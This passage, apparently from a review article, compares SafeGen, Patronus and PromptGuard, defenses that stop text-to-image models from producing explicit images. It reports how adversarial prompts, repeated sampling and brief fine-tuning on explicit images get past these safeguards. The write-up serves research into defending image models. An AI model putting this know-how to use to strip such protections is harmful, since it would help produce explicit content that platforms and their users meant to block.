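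Over-censorship is a harder problem because the requested nudity is itself harmless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SafeGen may blur nude sculptures. They say that adding pictures of sculptures and of men in beach shorts to the harmless training photos helped the model distinguish acceptable nudity from explicit images, but they give no rates in their discussion. The remedy is plausible, since the preservation loss trains the model to leave such pictures alone. But it brings back some of the difficulty SafeGen was meant to avoid, because somebody has to think of the kinds of acceptable nudity in advance, as they did with forbidden words in the older methods.

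The benchmark can't measure this problem, and on some prompts the problem raises the score. For example, one of the I2P prompts that Li and colleagues use to illustrate SafeGen's success consists only of the title and painter of a nineteenth-century picture of a bather. Blurring that picture raises NRR, but whether it should count as a success depends on the rules of the service, which would differ between a museum and a children's app. A better test would include art, medical images and beachwear as separate sets and report how often the model blurs each.

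### Attacks aimed at the defense, and repeated tries

Li and colleagues describe their SneakyPrompt prompts as a test against "adaptive adversaries," meaning attackers who adjust to the defense. But they report no search for prompts that defeat SafeGen itself. They call the prompts "re-use" prompts and don't say which model the search ran against. The test therefore shows at most that ready-made attacks transfer poorly to SafeGen. An attacker who can query the protected model, which Li and colleagues' threat model allows, could search for prompts that work on it. Qi and colleagues ran adaptive attacks only against their own method, not against SafeGen.

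The difference can be large. In *AEGIS*, an automated search made ESD fail almost four times as often. Ahn and Jung tested their defense, which retrains the text encoder, in both ways on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of version 1.4. Ready-made adversarial prompts succeeded 0.52% of the time on average. Attacks that used the defended model's own weights averaged 6.47%, and the strongest reached 18.31%. SafeGen changes a different part of the model, so it may hold up better or worse.

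That defense also shows how much text-based methods have improved since SafeGen. On I2P, it reduced the number of exposed body parts from 851 to 16, a removal rate of 98.1%, and 15 of the remaining 16 were feet, bellies or armpits. ESD left 105 in the same test. In 2026, the text-based method of Cai and colleagues had 1.7% of its I2P images flagged. SafeGen's lead over the text-based defenses of 2023 is thus no longer evidence that a defense has to ignore text to work well.

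Even a rate that low leaves room for a persistent user. The same prompt can give a safe picture from one random start and an explicit one from the next. If every prompt had an independent 1.7% chance of producing a flagged image, a user who tried one prompt 50 times would get at least one with probability

1 − 0.983⁵⁰ ≈ 58%

The same average could also mean that a few prompts nearly always work and the rest never do. In that case, a developer could look for what those few have in common and fix it. If the risk is small but spread over all prompts, the developer would need to limit repeated tries or filter the output instead. It is impossible to tell the two cases apart from one image per prompt, and nearly impossible from three. Li and colleagues used three in the combination experiment and one in the tests of loss weights, so their results don't show how often SafeGen would fail against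 someone who keeps trying.

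## What did the authors build next, and what did it show about SafeGen?

SafeGen's threat model leaves out attackers who can alter the image generator, yet its weights are public and anyone can retrain them. In October 2025, several members of the original team, including Xinfeng Li and Wenyuan Xu, addressed this gap with Patronus. It is designed to withstand a white-box adversary, an attacker who has the model's weights and can change them. Li was also co-first author of PromptGuard (January 2025, revised May 2026), which works through the prompt without changing the model's weights. Xu was not an author of that paper. Both papers retested SafeGen and reported less favorable results than the original paper did.

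### Fine-tuning undoes SafeGen

In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (briefly trained further) the U-Nets of ESD and SafeGen on 200 captioned explicit images. They then generated images from I2P prompts and used CLIP scores to check whether the images matched the prompts again. A black image scores about 15.7 on these prompts. ESD's score reached 32.5 after one iteration, and SafeGen's rose for ten iterations to reach 34.2. In the introduction, they give the breaking points as about two iterations for ESD and ten for SafeGen.

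SafeGen's own training took 1,000 steps, so it is much easier to undo than to create. This is plausible because SafeGen edits only the self-attention layers. The rest of the network probably keeps most of what it learned about naked bodies, and the attacker has only a small change to reverse.

The exact iteration counts are less certain, partly because CLIP scores don't measure how many images contain nudity. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, measured the share of nude images and found a slower relapse. The original model produced nudity for 97% of their test prompts and an ESD model for 6%. The ESD figure rose to between 19% and 23% after 50 steps of fine-tuning on explicit images, and to between 35% and 54% after 300 steps. The two papers may have used different variants of ESD, however. Gao and colleagues used ESD-u, while Li, Pang and colleagues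 describe theirs as an edit to the cross-attention layers, which fits ESD-x, the variant less suited to removing nudity. Gao and colleagues did not test SafeGen. The ten iterations are good evidence that SafeGen fails quickly, but the number could be quite different in another set-up.

Safety can also erode without an attack. People often fine-tune Stable Diffusion on a few pictures to add a face or an art style. In Gao and colleagues' test, 300 steps of fine-tuning on harmless images raised ESD's nudity rate from 6% to 15% and UCE's from 17% to 27%. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts SafeGen among methods of this type. It reports that harmless fine-tuning can make models protected by leading methods almost as harmful as they were originally. *SPQR* (2025) also found that safety often broke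 down, and proposes a benchmark that scores safety after such fine-tuning. The Patronus experiments cover only malicious fine-tuning, so they don't show how well SafeGen would hold up under harmless fine-tuning.

### A decoder that refuses

Patronus protects both the U-Net and the decoder. The decoder learns to reproduce harmless images as before and to output a blank for explicit ones. Apart from weighting factors, its first loss is

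L = ‖D(E(x_b)) − x_b‖² + ‖VGG(D(E(x_u))) − VGG(0)‖²

Here E is Stable Diffusion's encoder, D the decoder, x_b a benign image, x_u an unsafe one and 0 a black image. The second term compares features from VGG, an existing image-recognition network, because forcing every pixel to zero did more damage to benign images.

During generation, however, the decoder receives latents from the U-Net, which may differ from those the encoder makes. The researchers therefore had a captioning model describe each training image, generated new latents from the captions, and trained the decoder on these too. The decoder again learns to output a blank image for unsafe latents and to match the original decoder's output for benign ones. It never receives any text itself. It acts much like Stable Diffusion's old output filter, except that a user can't remove it by deleting a line of code.

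Li, Pang and colleagues edit the U-Net separately, training it to predict zero noise for explicit images so that the program has no noise to subtract. This zero-noise target replaces SafeGen's mosaic target. They say the next stage of their method could also strengthen SafeGen, but they started that stage from their own edited U-Net.

### Training against a simulated attacker

The next stage is non-fine-tunable learning, which trains a model so that later training on a chosen task works poorly. Some of the same researchers had already developed this idea in a method called Sophon.

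In each round, the program copies the model and simulates an attack on the copy. It picks fine-tuning settings at random from a list of common ones and trains the copy on explicit images for 20 steps. After every step, it tests the copy on other explicit images and measures how far the result is from the desired one, such as a blank picture. The sum of these measurements is the fine-tuning-resistance loss. The program then adjusts the original model to reduce this loss and discards the copy. The decoder and the U-Net each go through 1,500 rounds.

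Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the copy after 20 steps would take a great deal of memory. The researchers use an approximation, computing the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) at the copy's weights and applying it to the original:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ_copy)

They describe the procedure as min-max training, in which the attacker tries to recover as much as possible and the defender tries to suppress what was recovered. Formally, the attacker minimizes the error on explicit images and the defender maximizes the error that remains. This maximization was hard to make converge, so the defender instead minimizes the distance from a harmless output, which still works against the attacker's objective.

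A model that returned a blank for every prompt would satisfy the resistance loss perfectly. The benign loss rules this out. It trains the decoder to keep reproducing ordinary images and the U-Net to keep predicting noise correctly on captioned photographs. SafeGen's two losses had fixed weights, but Patronus recalculates them in every round. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses, the program chooses γ between 0 and 1 to minimize

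‖γ g₁ + (1 − γ) g₂‖²

If the gradients are perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 1, the minimum is at γ = 0.2, which gives the longer gradient the smaller weight. A small step against the combined gradient then reduces both losses at the same rate (0.2 × 2² = 0.8 × 1² = 0.8).

### How well Patronus holds

Li, Pang and colleagues first tested the defenses without fine-tuning, using SafeGen's released weights. They generated five images per prompt and counted an attack as successful if human evaluators found at least one image unsafe.

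| Prompt set | No defense | SafeGen | ESD | SLD Max | Patronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 40% | 40% | 9% | 11% | 3% |
| SneakyPrompt | 47% | 16% | 5% | 15% | 3% |
| MMA | 85% | 10% | 28% | 41% | 1% |

On I2P, SafeGen did no better than the unprotected model. An automatic classifier also found little difference, flagging 35% of SafeGen's images and 38% of the original's. It flagged only 6% of SafeGen's images on MMA, so it wasn't simply classifying mosaics as nudity. Qi and colleagues had also found SafeGen weak on I2P, but the team behind this test includes SafeGen's inventors, whose original paper reported a 92.7% removal rate on the same prompts.

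The figures also hint at what happens when a user retries a prompt. On SneakyPrompt, the classifier flagged 15% of SafeGen's images. If each image had an independent 15% chance of being unsafe, five tries would succeed for 56% of prompts, but the evaluators counted only 16%. Most failures therefore seem to come from a few prompts that work repeatedly. The comparison is imperfect because a classifier judged the images and people judged the prompts.

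Patronus did much better than the older methods in the fine-tuning test. After 500 iterations, its CLIP score on unsafe prompts was still about 16.5 according to the introduction, or 17.5 according to a figure caption. Both are close to the score of a black image, and the sample pictures remained corrupted. The protection held against attackers with fewer than 2,000 images and 500 iterations. Above that, it began to fail, and the model occasionally produced unsafe images. The researchers describe this as ten times the data and 25 times the computation needed to break the older methods.

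That is a real improvement, but 500 iterations is still a short attack, half the length of SafeGen's own training, which needed only one graphics processor. The more detailed tables, which cover attacks on the decoder alone under many settings, stop at 50 iterations. By then the most successful attack had reduced the error on explicit images to 0.019, from 0.032 ten iterations earlier, so the error was still falling fast. An unprotected decoder's error is about 0.003. The U-Net looks less resistant. With 3,000 image-caption pairs, two of the settings brought its error close to the original model's, and the researchers count this as resistance because the error stayed slightly higher.

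Patronus had little effect on ordinary images. Its FID on COCO captions was 23.6, the same as SafeGen's and close to the original model's 23.4, and it wrongly blocked about 1% of benign prompts. But this was an easy test, because the U-Net's benign training data also came from COCO. Like SafeGen's test, it is little evidence of how the model handles harmless nudity.

Two earlier projects had tried to defend text-to-image models against white-box adversaries, though Li, Pang and colleagues call Patronus the first attempt. Gao and colleagues simulated fine-tuning during training a year before Patronus, and *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, from 2024, had the same goal. Nobody outside the group appears to have published a test of Patronus. It would be most useful for a new model that has never been public in unprotected form.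 The unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 is already public, so someone who wants explicit images has no reason to attack a protected copy.

### PromptGuard

*PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) suits the opposite case, where a company keeps the model on its own servers. It adds four learned embeddings to the end of every prompt, one each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content. These embeddings don't correspond to real words. A user who has the weights can leave them out, just as they can remove SLD or a filter.

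The training data start from 789 harmful prompts, nearly half of them written by a language model. Stable Diffusion generates an image from each prompt, and an image-editing method makes a safe version that keeps the rest of the scene. For sexual prompts, the edit adds clothes to the people. The data also include 200 harmless prompts and their images. Training changes only the new embedding, not the model's weights. For a harmful prompt, training rewards noise predictions that lead toward the safe image and penalizes those that lead toward the original. For a harmless prompt, it rewards correct predictions.

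Unlike SafeGen, PromptGuard learns from images paired with text and is designed to produce a usable picture, which addresses the complaint that SafeGen's images are empty. Its embeddings transfer to Stable Diffusion 1.5 without retraining, where they reduced unsafe images on sexual prompts from 71.7% to 0.8%. On the larger SDXL, even new embeddings reduced them only from 51% to 23.5%.

Yuan and colleagues compared PromptGuard with eight alternatives, including the word-based UCE. The table shows the share of images that a classifier flagged.

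| Prompts | No defense | SafeGen | UCE | PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 71.17% | 2.20% | 1.83% | 1.50% |
| Violent | 30.00% | 30.83% | 8.17% | 5.17% |
| Political | 36.17% | 33.00% | 29.83% | 12.17% |
| Disturbing | 19.50% | 20.33% | 7.83% | 4.50% |

The three defenses are practically equal on sexual prompts. Most of the percentages fit a test of 600 images, which would mean nine flagged images for PromptGuard, eleven for UCE and about thirteen for SafeGen. But a second, stricter judge, LlavaGuard, flagged 3.83% of the images for PromptGuard and about 11% for each of the others. Yuan and colleagues left out I2P's sexual prompts, which they considered low in quality, so this test excludes the set on which SafeGen does worst.

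SafeGen had no effect on violence, even after retraining. According to a table note, the team retrained it on PromptGuard's data for fairness. The appendix indicates that they did so for the violent, political and disturbing categories and used the released weights for sexual content. Violent scenes may vary too much for an edit that depends on a shared visual pattern. But SafeGen also needs a censored copy of every training image, and its mosaic tool recognizes only nudity. The paper doesn't explain what the team used instead of the mosaic, so a poor substitute could also explain the result.

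In *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025), by contrast, SafeGen lowers the rate of unsafe images on violent prompts from 32% to 13%. Its results in that paper are within three percentage points of SLD's in all seven categories, which suggests that the test combined the two methods, as Jing and colleagues may also have done. Yuan and colleagues measured 1.41 seconds per image for SafeGen, 1.38 for the original model and 7.06 for SLD Max, which confirms that SafeGen alone adds almost no time.

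Jing and colleagues, who were proposing a competing method, also tested PromptGuard. They measured rates of 1.99% on sexual prompts and 6.47% on violent ones, close to those Yuan and colleagues had originally reported. PromptGuard somewhat lowers image quality on harmless prompts. In Yuan and colleagues' test, its CLIP score was 25.96, compared with 26.52 for the original model and 26.56 for SafeGen. Their table also shows higher scores for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the safety filter, which contradicts their claim that PromptGuard beat the other seven protection methods on this measure.

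### Is text-agnostic editing more robust?

Yuan and colleagues also ran both SneakyPrompt variants and MMA, the kind of disguised prompts that a defense trained without words should withstand.

| Attack | No defense | SafeGen | UCE | PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt-N (natural words) | 52.26% | 15.08% | 3.02% | 0.00% |
| SneakyPrompt-P (invented words) | 46.23% | 13.57% | 4.02% | 1.51% |
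| MMA | 82.91% | 6.53% | 11.06% | 5.53% |

On SneakyPrompt-N, which attacks with natural words, SafeGen let through five times as many unsafe images as UCE, though it should handle such words especially well. The percentages fit 199 images per attack, so the counts are thirty and six. That gap is too large to dismiss, and it remained under LlavaGuard, which flagged 21.61% for SafeGen and 9.05% for UCE. On MMA, SafeGen did better than UCE and about as well as PromptGuard. PromptGuard led by only two images, and LlavaGuard reversed the order, flagging 7.04% for SafeGen and 9.55% for PromptGuard.

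The authors' interest in PromptGuard is a reason to discount its lead over the other methods. It matters less when comparing SafeGen with UCE, because Li had no obvious motive to make SafeGen look worse than a competitor's older method. Retraining probably doesn't explain the gap between those two either, since these attacks concern sexual content, for which the team apparently used the released weights.

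SafeGen's result on SneakyPrompt is fairly stable. Qi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 15.0%, the Patronus team 16%, and Yuan and colleagues 14% to 15%, though they defined failure differently. Results for the word-based methods vary more. ESD failed on 38.5% of these prompts in Qi and colleagues' test and on 5% in the Patronus test. A comparison between SafeGen and word-based editing therefore depends heavily on how someone sets up the word-based method. Yuan and colleagues had UCE erase every unsafe concept they supplied, which lowered its CLIP score on harmless prompts to 25.35, while SafeGen's did not fall.

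SafeGen may miss nudity in pictures unlike the pornographic ones it learned from, which would explain both these results and its weakness on I2P. MMA prompts made the unprotected model produce unsafe images 83% of the time, and those images probably resemble SafeGen's training set. SneakyPrompt and I2P prompts lead to unsafe images less often. If so, SafeGen's protection still depends on the hundred pictures used to train it, even though training without text means it doesn't depend on a list of words. Retraining SafeGen with explicit paintings and illustrations and repeating the I2P test would check this explanation.
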